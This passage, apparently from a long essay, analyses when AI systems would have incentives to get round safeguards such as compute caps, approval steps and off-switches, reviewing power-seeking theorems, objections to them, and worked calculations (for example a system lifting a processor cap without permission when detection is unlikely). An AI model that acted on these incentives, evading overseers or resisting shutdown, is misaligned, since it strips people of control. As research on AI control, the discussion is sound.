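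Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. The number of rules that get all 992 right and answer the rest in any way has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules are useless on new problems. Judging by that count, the network should have failed to learn addition. But such networks do generalise to new problems, and larger ones usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope blame the wrong prediction on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any.

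Several commenters replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Training determines a network's internal settings, and many combinations of settings can implement the same rule. Suppose the settings amount to 100 bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ combinations implement it, while a rule that takes 50 bits has only 2⁵⁰. The simpler rule is about a billion times more common. Counting combinations of settings would therefore favour simple rules such as addition, and the commenters think it could still favour unwanted goals.

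A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. This seems to me to support a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests, namely that a count can be evidence only when its weighting is defended.

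Belrose and Pope also discuss a plan search in which a hospital's system asks a language model for N operation plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a very large N to produce absurd plans, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to produce plans for hacking the classifier or blackmailing the administrators, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give such schemes extreme scores.

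This is a good objection to assuming that a wider search always finds a circumventing plan, but it depends on how plans are scored. The classifier responds to features of a plan's text, whereas the compute job scored plans by their predicted results. A planner that correctly predicts that lifting a cap will double its output has a reason to score that plan highly, whether or not it has seen a similar one.

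In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author takes a milder position, allowing that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. For example, a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A critic answered that friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost any space unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the weighting, which the author called a counting argument about counting arguments.

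*Counting arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to creationist calculations of the odds against life, which assume everything had to appear at once and ignore the gradual steps. It also observes that most things that work are similar to other things that work. This helps training find good solutions, but it also means that a banned plan tends to have similar alternatives that work nearly as well.

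Belrose has asked how anyone could establish a measure on the space of possible minds that isn't totally arbitrary. The question is easier to answer for plans, because a plan generator is an actual program. Researchers can draw plans from it and count how many get past a safeguard.

### Attempts to measure the share

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often high-scoring plans in an open-ended task circumvent safeguards. There is therefore no measurement to compare with the one-in-a-thousand figure or Bensinger's "very high probability".

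The nearest measurement concerns choices rather than plans. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available language model, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same conflicts in several ways, from a choice between two letters to a simulated mailbox that the model had to explore with tools. For open-ended responses, they split the rate of harmful action into two factors:

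harmful-action rate = share of runs that resolve the conflict × share of those that resolve it harmfully

A model that chooses harm in 2% of runs may reach a decision every time and rarely choose harm, or it may reach a decision in only 4% of runs and choose harm in half of those. In the second case, a model that was better at reaching a decision could be far more dangerous. Jaipersaud and Creager found that low rates in their agentic environments came mostly from runs that never resolved the conflict, rather than from refusals.

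As expected, depth also lowered the rate of harmful action. The rate fell when the model had to discover the conflict for itself, and it fell further the more the model had to discover. These results come from one fairly old model, and not all of the harmful actions were ways around safeguards. The researchers also decided in advance which harmful action would preserve the goal, so we can't tell from the rates how many other routes the model might have found.

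A direct measurement would require fixing a task, a safeguard and a plan generator, sampling many plans, and recording each plan's score, its length and whether it gets past the safeguard. Testers would have to try the plans in a sandbox, since a plan that appears to get past the safeguard may fail when carried out. The result would apply only to that generator, so a new model or set of tools would require another measurement.

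## Whether power-seeking theorems cover the removal of restrictions

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour actions which preserve an agent's options or increase its power. Their theorems mostly concern shutdown, and none is about a spending cap or an approval step. But every restriction removes some options, so part of the mathematics should apply to restrictions in general.

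### Counting the goals that favour more options

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The action the agent chooses in each state sets the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total of rewards.

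They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions. They write this quantity in capitals to separate it from power in the everyday sense:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn from state *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which is subtracted because the agent is already there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

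Suppose each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can move to any of *n* states and stay there will choose the one with the highest reward, so its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 5/6 for five.

Turner and colleagues determine what "most" goals favour by reshuffling a reward function's values among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A, or in room B, and the rewards for these are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would stay on in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, it would stay on in nine cases out of ten.

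The main theorem about actions compares two choices, say going left and going right. Suppose the futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, apart from the names of the states, and the agent can reach these states only by choosing left or right now. Then, at any discount factor, going right is optimal for at least as many permutations of a reward function as going left. The proof pairs each reward function that makes left strictly better with one that makes right strictly better, by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

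A second theorem, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, requires a less exact symmetry. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score. The tendency can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues, for example, expect optimal policies to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would reduce the available options.

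More POWER does not always make an action better. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two routes leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER of 2/3. The second route is still optimal twice as often as the first, because the first is a detour for most reward functions. Similarly, a system that can finish its job under a compute cap would waste time by getting the cap lifted first.

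POWER also counts options that a real search would never find. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a state where the number of possible actions has ten billion digits, and only two of those actions lead to two of its three endings. That state has more POWER than a neighbouring state with two easy-to-find endings, but an agent learning by trial and error would do better in the neighbouring state.

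They also acknowledge that their agents see the whole state of the world and act optimally, which learned policies rarely do, and that designers don't pick reward functions at random. They conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a long horizon tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents act optimally. It considers procedures that are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting redirects them to other outcomes. For example, an agent might reach the best-rewarded of ten outcomes only 70% of the time. If reshuffling the rewards redirects it just as reliably to any of the other nine, most settings still send it to one of those nine. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*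 (2022), adds that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's training, because training does not choose settings by reshuffling them. If the agent never encountered shutdown in training, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state absent from training produces a new goal that fits the training data equally well. If the agent can keep returning to that other state, it can collect the reward there repeatedly, whereas it can collect the reward for shutdown only once.

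For example, suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the other state is worth 1 per visit. With a discount factor of 0.95, visiting the other state at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the agent avoids shutdown even though shutdown has the higher reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the repeated visits are worth only 2, and the agent accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent avoids shutdown with either discount factor.

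This is a better basis for predictions than counting all possible goals, but it assumes that training could actually produce any goal that fits it. Training on shutdown would block the swap, because the two goals would then earn different rewards in training. Clark also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these theorems to them.

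### Tarsney's kinds of power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a model without rewards at each step. His agents move through a decision tree and care only about the final outcome. Each plan gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but has randomly generated utilities. The distribution of utilities must treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible values, and give zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally. He then asks which choices such an agent would tend to make under every distribution that meets these conditions.

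| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More often than B |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and everything close to those lotteries in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B and more if some outcomes swapped places | At least as often as B |
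| Permuted interiority | B would lie in A's interior if some outcomes swapped places | More often than B |

Tarsney calls the result absolute convergence if the agent chooses A with probability 1, strict convergence if it chooses A more often than the alternative, and weak convergence if it chooses A at least as often. Permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence because the additional options may be useless to agents that would not already have chosen A. In his example, one path gives outcome 1 a slightly better chance than outcome 2, and the other offers two lotteries that both favour outcome 2. Agents that prefer outcome 1 take the first path and agents that prefer outcome 2 take the second, so the extra lottery doesn't lead any more agents to choose the second path.

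Survival fits the first row because a surviving agent could usually choose to do nothing, with much the same result as if it no longer existed. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

### Removing a restriction for free

The inclusion result applies directly to safeguards. Suppose a restriction blocks some plans, and the system can remove it without using resources, taking risks or otherwise affecting the world. As with loosening a cap, the system keeps its old options and gains new ones. For any goal that depends only on outcomes, it can't do worse than before, and for some such goals it will do better.

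The share of goals served by removing a restriction depends on the restriction. If three of five possible outcomes are locked, and the outcomes' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is locked with probability 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the best outcome is already available, and removing the lock makes no difference to the system. Tarsney's random agents break ties at random, so 80% of them would remove the lock.

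Some restrictions hold a system back whatever it is trying to do. Suppose a system with little computing power can raise the probability of any one outcome to at most 50%, while a system with more can raise it to 90%, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other outcomes in both cases. The first system's set of available lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) lies in the interior of the second's, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes would rather have the extra computing power. A tight compute or spending cap on a system with many possible uses may come close to this. An approval step for one kind of action is more like a restriction that blocks particular outcomes.

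This may be only a truism. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense as free power, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. In the interiority case, every agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain the extra power, while only some would in the inclusion case.

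### When removal has a price

Now suppose that unlocking the three outcomes costs 0.2. It pays only if the best locked outcome beats the best open one by more than that, which has probability

∫ 2*x* × (1 − (*x* + 0.2)³) d*x* ≈ 0.34, with *x* running from 0 to 0.8.

Here 2*x* is the density of the better of the two open outcomes, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the three locked outcomes is worth more than *x* + 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 for unlocking reduces the share of goals that favour it from 60% to 34%. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of locked outcomes.

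| Outcomes locked, out of five | Average gain from free unlocking | Unlocking helps if it is free | Unlocking pays if it costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 60% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 80% | 60% |

With three outcomes locked, the 0.2 lost by unlocking them is more than the average gain. Unlocking is still worthwhile for about 34% of goals, because the gain is large for a few of them. A risk of failure has a similar effect. If unlocking has no fixed loss but a one-in-four chance of leaving the system with something worth 0, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is 0.6 × 0.75², which is also about 34%.

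These percentages depend on the uniform distribution. If removing the restriction has a downside, the new set of lotteries no longer contains the old one, and the choice can depend entirely on what kind of goals the system is likely to have. Suppose an attempt to unlock the outcomes succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise produces one of the five outcomes at random. Leaving the lock alone guarantees the system whichever of two outcomes it chooses.

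An agent that is easy to please might value four outcomes at 1 and one at 0. At least one open outcome is worth 1 to this agent, while the attempt is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it never makes the attempt. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. If the good outcome is open, it doesn't make the attempt. If the good outcome is locked, which happens 60% of the time, it does, because the attempt is worth 0.84 and the open outcomes are worth 0. Neither population favors any particular outcome overall, but the easy-to-please agents never attempt removal, while the hard-to-please agents attempt it 60% of the time.

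Tarsney proves that this problem is unavoidable, because no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His example compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one outcome three times as likely as any other. Easy-to-please agents want the first, while hard-to-please agents want the second.

Removal can close off options without causing this problem. If getting past a lock opens three outcomes but permanently closes the two already open, permuted inclusion still ranks the two situations, and 60% of agents with independent uniform values would make the exchange. But real safeguards seldom involve such simple exchanges. In the compute job, lifting the cap without permission risked a reaction from the administrator that working under the cap did not.

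Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Such power includes nearly everything the alternatives would provide, so the gaps in the ranking matter less. He expects the theory to predict relatively little where many agents hold each other in check, and where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives. A system that acquires 100 extra processors is clearly in the second situation.

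### Agents that care how a result came about

The inclusion result assumes that a system cares only about outcomes. Gallow drops this assumption. He calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if the description of each outcome includes which act the agent chose. He thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. For example, a system might prefer finishing 500 runs with the cap in place to finishing the same 500 after removing it.

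With that distinction, the options after removal no longer include the old ones, even if removal carries no penalty. In the example with five outcomes, the system now chooses among seven, two with the lock intact and five with it removed. If all seven values are independent and uniform, removal leads to the best outcome 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. No agents are indifferent any more, and the other 29% do better by leaving the lock alone. If removal lowers the value of each outcome that follows it by 0.2, perhaps because training has given the system some aversion to breaking locks, the share of agents that favours removal falls to 42%.

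Gallow also assumes that learning how much an agent values one outcome reveals nothing about how it values the others, which is hard to accept here. A system that likes finishing 500 runs with the cap in place will probably like finishing 500 runs without it almost as much. An aversion to removing caps would lower the value of every outcome that involves removing one, so those values would also be correlated. Developers can influence both patterns, but a model with independent values leaves them out.

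Gallow proves five propositions about agents with random desires. According to the first two, whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other, and in a grand-world decision any available act is the best under some desires. According to the fifth, when there are *n* acts to choose from, each has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of being best.

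I think the third proposition does little to weaken the case for circumvention, although it seems to threaten instrumental convergence. Under this proposition, an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that when A and B are whole plans, this doesn't answer the question people care about, which is whether the best plan is likely to begin with some particular step, such as improving one's technology. I think the objection is right. In the example above with seven possibilities, any one of the five outcomes after removal has a 50% chance of beating either of the two with the lock intact, but the best of all seven comes after removal 71% of the time.

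Earlier, Gallow described a bias against plans that begin by gaining power. His fourth proposition is that, if desires follow a normal distribution, agents are more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This is because an uncertain act mixes good and bad results, so its expected value is rarely extreme and rarely the highest. The spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes.

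In the compute job, working under the cap has one certain result and a spread of 1. Lifting the cap without permission has two possible results, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a spread of 0.91. Asking for permission also has two, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a spread of 0.72. For an agent with random desires about these results, the bias therefore favours working under the cap most and asking least. An approval step is at a disadvantage because the system can't be sure what a person will decide.

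Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. It will probably wait on the first day, since the first prize is unlikely to be the best. But this bias can favour a dangerous act over a safe one. In another example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so a random agent that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. The same bias could favour a risky attempt to get around a safeguard, even if failure would lead to shutdown.

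Which bias is stronger depends on the decision, and Gallow says he doesn't know which would win in the critic's example. He adds that an option can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely, and that whether an agent pursues something useful also depends on what it must give up to get it. His results leave the argument from plan search with a modest bias towards circumvention when the goals are unknown. They matter less when the objective is known, as in the compute job, because one can then compare the scores.

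### Three objections from Thorstad

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first, "premise shifting", is that the theorems support the wrong claim. An argument for catastrophe has to show that systems will want enough power to disempower humanity. Showing that they would avoid shutdown only helps explain why people could not stop a system that already wanted that much power. This is a fair objection to using the theorems to argue for catastrophe, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim about safeguards, because an off-switch is a safeguard and avoiding shutdown is a way around it.

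His second objection is that the threat might not survive a simple change to the model. The change replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can move around freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

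The chance that the best outcome is locked depends on how one describes the outcomes, just as the share of circumventing plans depended on how one described the actions. Suppose someone divides one of the two open outcomes into 100 versions that differ only in the colour of a label. There are now 101 open outcomes and three locked ones, so the chance falls from 60% to about 3%, although nothing important about the lock has changed. The inclusion result still holds, because free removal of the lock can't make any goal over outcomes harder to achieve, however finely one divides them.

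Thorstad's third objection is that permutations of an agent's values are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and its other options at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has and chooses shutdown. The number of permutations that favor avoiding shutdown is relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

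Thorstad compares this to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more ways to produce a criminal. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make the person any more likely to have grown up to commit one. He expects a superintelligent system with even imperfect moral learning to be similarly unlikely to acquire the harmful values.

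This seems the most damaging of the three objections, since it applies to any argument that treats an agent's values as a random draw, including the 60% figure above. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by counting only goals that training does not distinguish. But they don't show how likely training is to produce each of those goals, and a system that has learned from human writing probably won't treat them all as equally natural. Tarsney also considers that an agent might be averse to power itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely, so a tendency to seek power might remain. But developers who deliberately train a system to respect restrictions do know something about its preferences.

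### What "The Veto Variable" proves

Clark takes a different approach that requires no count of goals. The argument concerns a veto, people's standing power to change, suspend or end what a system is doing. If *X* is what the system would expect to achieve without any override, *v* is the chance of an override and *L* is the average loss when one happens, then

expected achievement = *X* − *v* × *L*

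With *X* = 100, *v* = 10% and *L* = 60, the system's expected value is 94, rising to 97 if the chance of an override falls to 5%. Clark's first claim is that a lower chance of override is better for any goal that takes time to achieve and doesn't itself require human welfare, provided that the system treats the goal as settled and assigns no corrective value to being overridden.

Clark describes this claim as "nearly analytic", meaning it follows almost directly from its conditions. The claim depends heavily on those conditions. If overseers also prevented an average loss of 8 by catching mistakes, their presence would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 to the system, even if it were certain of its goal. The average loss from an override must also stay fixed. If the chance of an override doubles from 5% to 10% only because more cautious people start making minor corrections, and the average loss falls from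 60 to 25, the expected loss falls from 3 to 2.5.

The claim holds for each such goal separately, so neither Dreamland nor the inertness of permutations affects it. Clark makes the same point in reply to Gallow, whose results depend on a distribution of desires. But the claim gives only the direction of the incentive. The system could respond by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them, and Clark leaves the choice to "a price comparison the agent will perform".

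That comparison can easily favour compliance. A response that lowers the system's expected value by 2 and works half the time can be worthwhile only if overrides lower it by more than 4 on average. In the example, a 10% chance of override lowered it by 6, so an attempt might be worthwhile. A 5% chance would lower it by only 3, so an attempt would not be. A system that people seldom have reason to override therefore has little to gain from weakening the veto. The claim also doesn't cover a plain spending cap, which limits a system without anyone intervening. Any case for circumventing such a cap must rest on the inclusion result and the loss involved in removing it.

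The second claim is about systems whose goal does require human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat such a goal, but gaining control over the few people who hold the veto might not. Suppose 1,000 overseers supervise a system whose goal is to maximise the total welfare of 10 million people, including the overseers. If everyone is equally well off and controlling the overseers harms only them, the loss is at most 0.01% of the total. On Clark's assumptions, that loss alone wouldn't deter the system if control improved its results by even 1%.

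Logically, Clark is right that a goal that protects people's welfare doesn't automatically protect their authority. But Clark accepts that the claim fails if the goal treats each person's autonomy as inviolable, or if living under unaccountable control harms everyone subject to it. In the second case, the harm extends to all 10 million people. The numerical threshold also depends on assuming that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare, which Clark says is a stipulation rather than a finding. Clark also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common systems with settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether trained systems assign no value to having people correct their mistakes.

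## Which goals and horizons make circumvention worth choosing

Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. Similarly, a system might do better without its cap and still have no good reason to remove it. Whether removal is worth choosing depends on what the system wants, how long it can wait and what else it could do.

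### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be valuable for most agents to have. To predict that agents will pursue them, we must also show that pursuing them would be rational, which also depends on the effort, the risk of failure and the alternatives. Gallow complains that the common phrase "will be incentivised" covers both claims, so people can defend the easier one and then rely on the harder one.

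Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would find the costs very low. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. His answer holds for costs such as breaking a promise, which bother only an agent that cares about promises. It is less convincing for the risk of failure, because a more capable system will usually fail less often whatever it wants.

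Thorstad used his bank-robbery example to separate the claim that something would be useful to an agent (Goal Realization) from the claim that the agent will try to get it (Goal Pursuit). Arguments about catastrophe need a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Lifting a processor cap without permission falls between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system that asks the administrator for more processors is already pursuing them, so Goal Pursuit could be true of every system even if none of them broke a cap. Breaking a cap also requires some disregard for the administrator's authority.

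Thorstad's case is strongest where the argument for catastrophe depends on a system having extreme disregard for people. He points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not in a way that leads to catastrophe. To cause one, the system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. Thorstad doubts that training will produce either, because language models understand instructions much better than the simple agents in most examples of misdirected goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

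That answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weak evidence about how a system would treat a cap that keeps it from meeting a deadline, where the harm is small and the user does want the job finished.

### Five goals for the compute job

Only the goal in the compute job changes in the next table. The administrator still has a 40% chance of agreeing to a request and a 10% chance of noticing an unauthorised change.

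| Goal | Best permitted plan | Lifting the cap | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many runs as possible in ten days, with no upper limit | 1,080 | 1,620 | Lifting the cap |
| 400 runs | 400 | 365 | Permitted plan |
| 1,000 runs in ten days, then nothing more | 760 | 905 | Lifting the cap |
| The same 1,000 runs, less 150 for an unauthorised change | 760 | 755 | Permitted plan |
| The same 1,000 runs, with unauthorised changes forbidden | 760 | Excluded | Permitted plan |

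With the open-ended goal, the system can always use more processors. Both plans in that row also speed up the code, so the system completes 1,800 runs if it gets all 150 processors. The permitted plan gets them 40% of the time and otherwise completes 600 runs, while the unauthorised plan gets them 90% of the time and otherwise completes none.

Circumvention can add only a limited amount when the system can fully meet its goal. If a permitted plan has a 98% chance of finishing the job, no other plan can improve on it by more than two percentage points, so an attempt with more than a 2% chance of ruining the job isn't worth making. If the permitted plan works only 70% of the time, circumvention could add up to 30 percentage points.

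Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) gives two examples of goals that great wealth would not serve. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

Limiting a goal to one task removes some reasons for circumvention but not others. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving itself or hoarding resources first would be irrational, because that would delay the delivery. Russell's coffee robot has an equally short errand, but it can gain from disabling its off-switch if someone might press it before the coffee arrives. A system with one task has no use for advantages that come after the task ends, but it can still gain by removing whatever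 blocks the task, such as the cap in the compute job.

### Penalties and rules

With the deduction of 150, the permitted plan is ahead by only five runs. If the cluster, the cap and the job all became ten times as large and the deduction stayed the same, lifting the cap would score 8,900, against 7,600 for the best permitted plan. A fixed deduction that prevents circumvention in small tests can therefore fail when more is at stake.

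The wording of the deduction matters too. If the system loses the 150 only when the administrator notices the change, the expected deduction is 15, and lifting the cap scores 890. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence, describes this as a general tendency of systems that search for ways to maximise an objective, in which "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

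A rule that forbids a system from making unauthorised changes avoids the problem of scale, as a limit built into a solver does. Such a rule covers only the system's own actions, unlike a goal of having people and programs keep the rules. A system that tried to minimise the number of broken caps in a company might break one cap to stop other programs from breaking five, which a rule against breaking caps would forbid.

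The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem remains, since a rule against changing the cap may not cover persuading someone else to change it. Results are also uncertain, so a ban on every plan with any chance of breaking the cap would forbid almost everything, and a designer would probably have to allow some small chance. If the limit is 1% per plan, a system that carries out 100 plans at that limit has about a 63% chance of breaking the cap at least once, assuming the chances are independent.

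### Indifference to the off-switch

A designer might instead try to make the system neutral about a safeguard, so that it has no reason to interfere either way. Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem, summarised by Thorstad, about when this fails. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Its preferences among these actions depend only on how they change the chance of shutdown.

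Suppose carrying on is worth 100 to the agent and shutdown is worth 40. If preventing the shutdown button from being pressed lowers the chance of shutdown from 10% to 2%, the agent gains 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 in expected value. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers carrying on in this way will reliably choose prevention, while one that prefers shutdown will try to press the button. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose objective penalizes interfering with the button, because that agent also cares which action it takes.

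*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple way to remove the preference: making the reward for shutdown equal to what the agent would otherwise have expected. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a machine that learns what a person wants.) In the example, shutdown would then also be worth 100, so the agent would gain nothing by preventing it. If avoiding the button would reduce its reward even slightly, the agent lets people shut it down. But an indifferent agent gives no weight to keeping the safeguard, so if it found another use for the button's hardware, it would take the button apart for even a slight benefit.

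*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, describes Vincent Conitzer's proposal for an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. That agent would have no reason to resist shutdown. But by Thornley's theorem, it would try to cause shutdown even when people wanted it to keep working, so they would lose control over when it stopped.

### Are single-minded goals necessary?

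Amodei objected in part that arguments for power-seeking assume a system with a single goal. Adding a goal that favours the administrator's authority could protect the cap, but only if that goal's weight exceeds the combined gain to all the system's other goals.

A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology* argues that a system with many goals would end up behaving as if it had one. Suppose a system values *a* units of one good at 10(1 − e^−*a*) and *b* units of another at ln(1 + *b*), and divides its resources between them to maximize total value. With 2 units to spend, it spends everything on the first good. With 10 units, it spends about 58% on the second, and with 1,000 units, about 99%. The value of the first good levels off quickly, so almost all further resources go to the second.

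This answers Amodei only for a system that has vast resources and will trade any of its values for any other. A system with modest resources still divides them between its goals, and a system with a rule it will not trade away follows that rule however many resources it has.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* partly agrees with Amodei on the other part of the objection, how a system chooses its actions. It argues that systems that accomplish difficult things by imitating people are not ruthless by default, because the people they copy are not. But it expects developers to turn to consequentialist systems, which search for actions that bring about what they want, because it considers such search the only way to reach superintelligence. One commenter replied that a system built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals even as further training made it more consequentialist.

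Amodei observes that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable, because longer tasks require it. His objection is therefore strongest for systems that mainly imitate people. It is less reassuring about systems trained to get results on long tasks, unless the training also makes them respect the limits on how to get those results.

### How patient the system has to be

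Suppose removing a restriction costs 20 now, takes five steps and then yields 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth

γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵/(1 − γ)

Removal is worthwhile if this total exceeds 20. The total is 5.9 at γ = 0.9 and 95 at γ = 0.99, and it passes 20 near γ = 0.96. One can also read γ as the chance that the task continues for another step, so the average task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps. Removal is then a mistake in tasks that average 10 steps, roughly break-even at 25, and worthwhile at 100.

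The turning point depends more on the cost than on the delay.

| Cost now | Steps before it yields anything | Turning point for γ | Average task length at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.889 | 9 steps |
| 20 | 5 | 0.959 | 25 steps |
| 20 | 50 | 0.981 | 52 steps |
| 200 | 5 | 0.995 | 205 steps |

Multiplying the delay by ten roughly doubles the required task length, while multiplying the cost by ten increases it about eightfold. A designer who can raise either the delay or the cost of circumvention would therefore usually do better to raise the cost.

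Developers can shorten a system's horizon in training, as researchers have tried with reinforcement-learning agents. People can also shorten the time a circumvention stays useful. Suppose γ is 0.99, but after each step there is a 5% chance that someone permanently restores the restriction. The gains from removing it then fall from 95 to γ⁵/(1 − 0.95γ), or about 16, and removal is no longer worthwhile. Routine checks can thus discourage a patient system from circumvention without changing its goal, if it expects the checks and cannot easily interfere with them.

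*The Law of Stop* reports Thornley's conclusion that patience, one of the qualities that make an agent useful, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. This is because a patient agent will give up more now for a lasting gain. But a patient agent also gives more weight to a lasting loss. Suppose permitted work yields 9 per step, successful circumvention yields 10, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing from then on. Even if the agent gives up nothing upfront, the attempt is worthwhile only if 10(1 − *q*) exceeds 9, where *q* is the chance of failure. If *q* is above 10%, the attempt isn't worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

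Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AI systems with unlimited horizons would be commercially useful. Some useful tasks need fairly long horizons, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A system could also acquire an unlimited horizon by accident. For example, developers might train it to be harmless, and it might take this to include preventing harm in the distant future.

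### The best permitted option

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and goals. He is less sure that their incentives would favour "going rogue". For comparing the best rogue option with the best permitted one, he identifies five things to consider, which fit into a simple formula. Going rogue is worthwhile if

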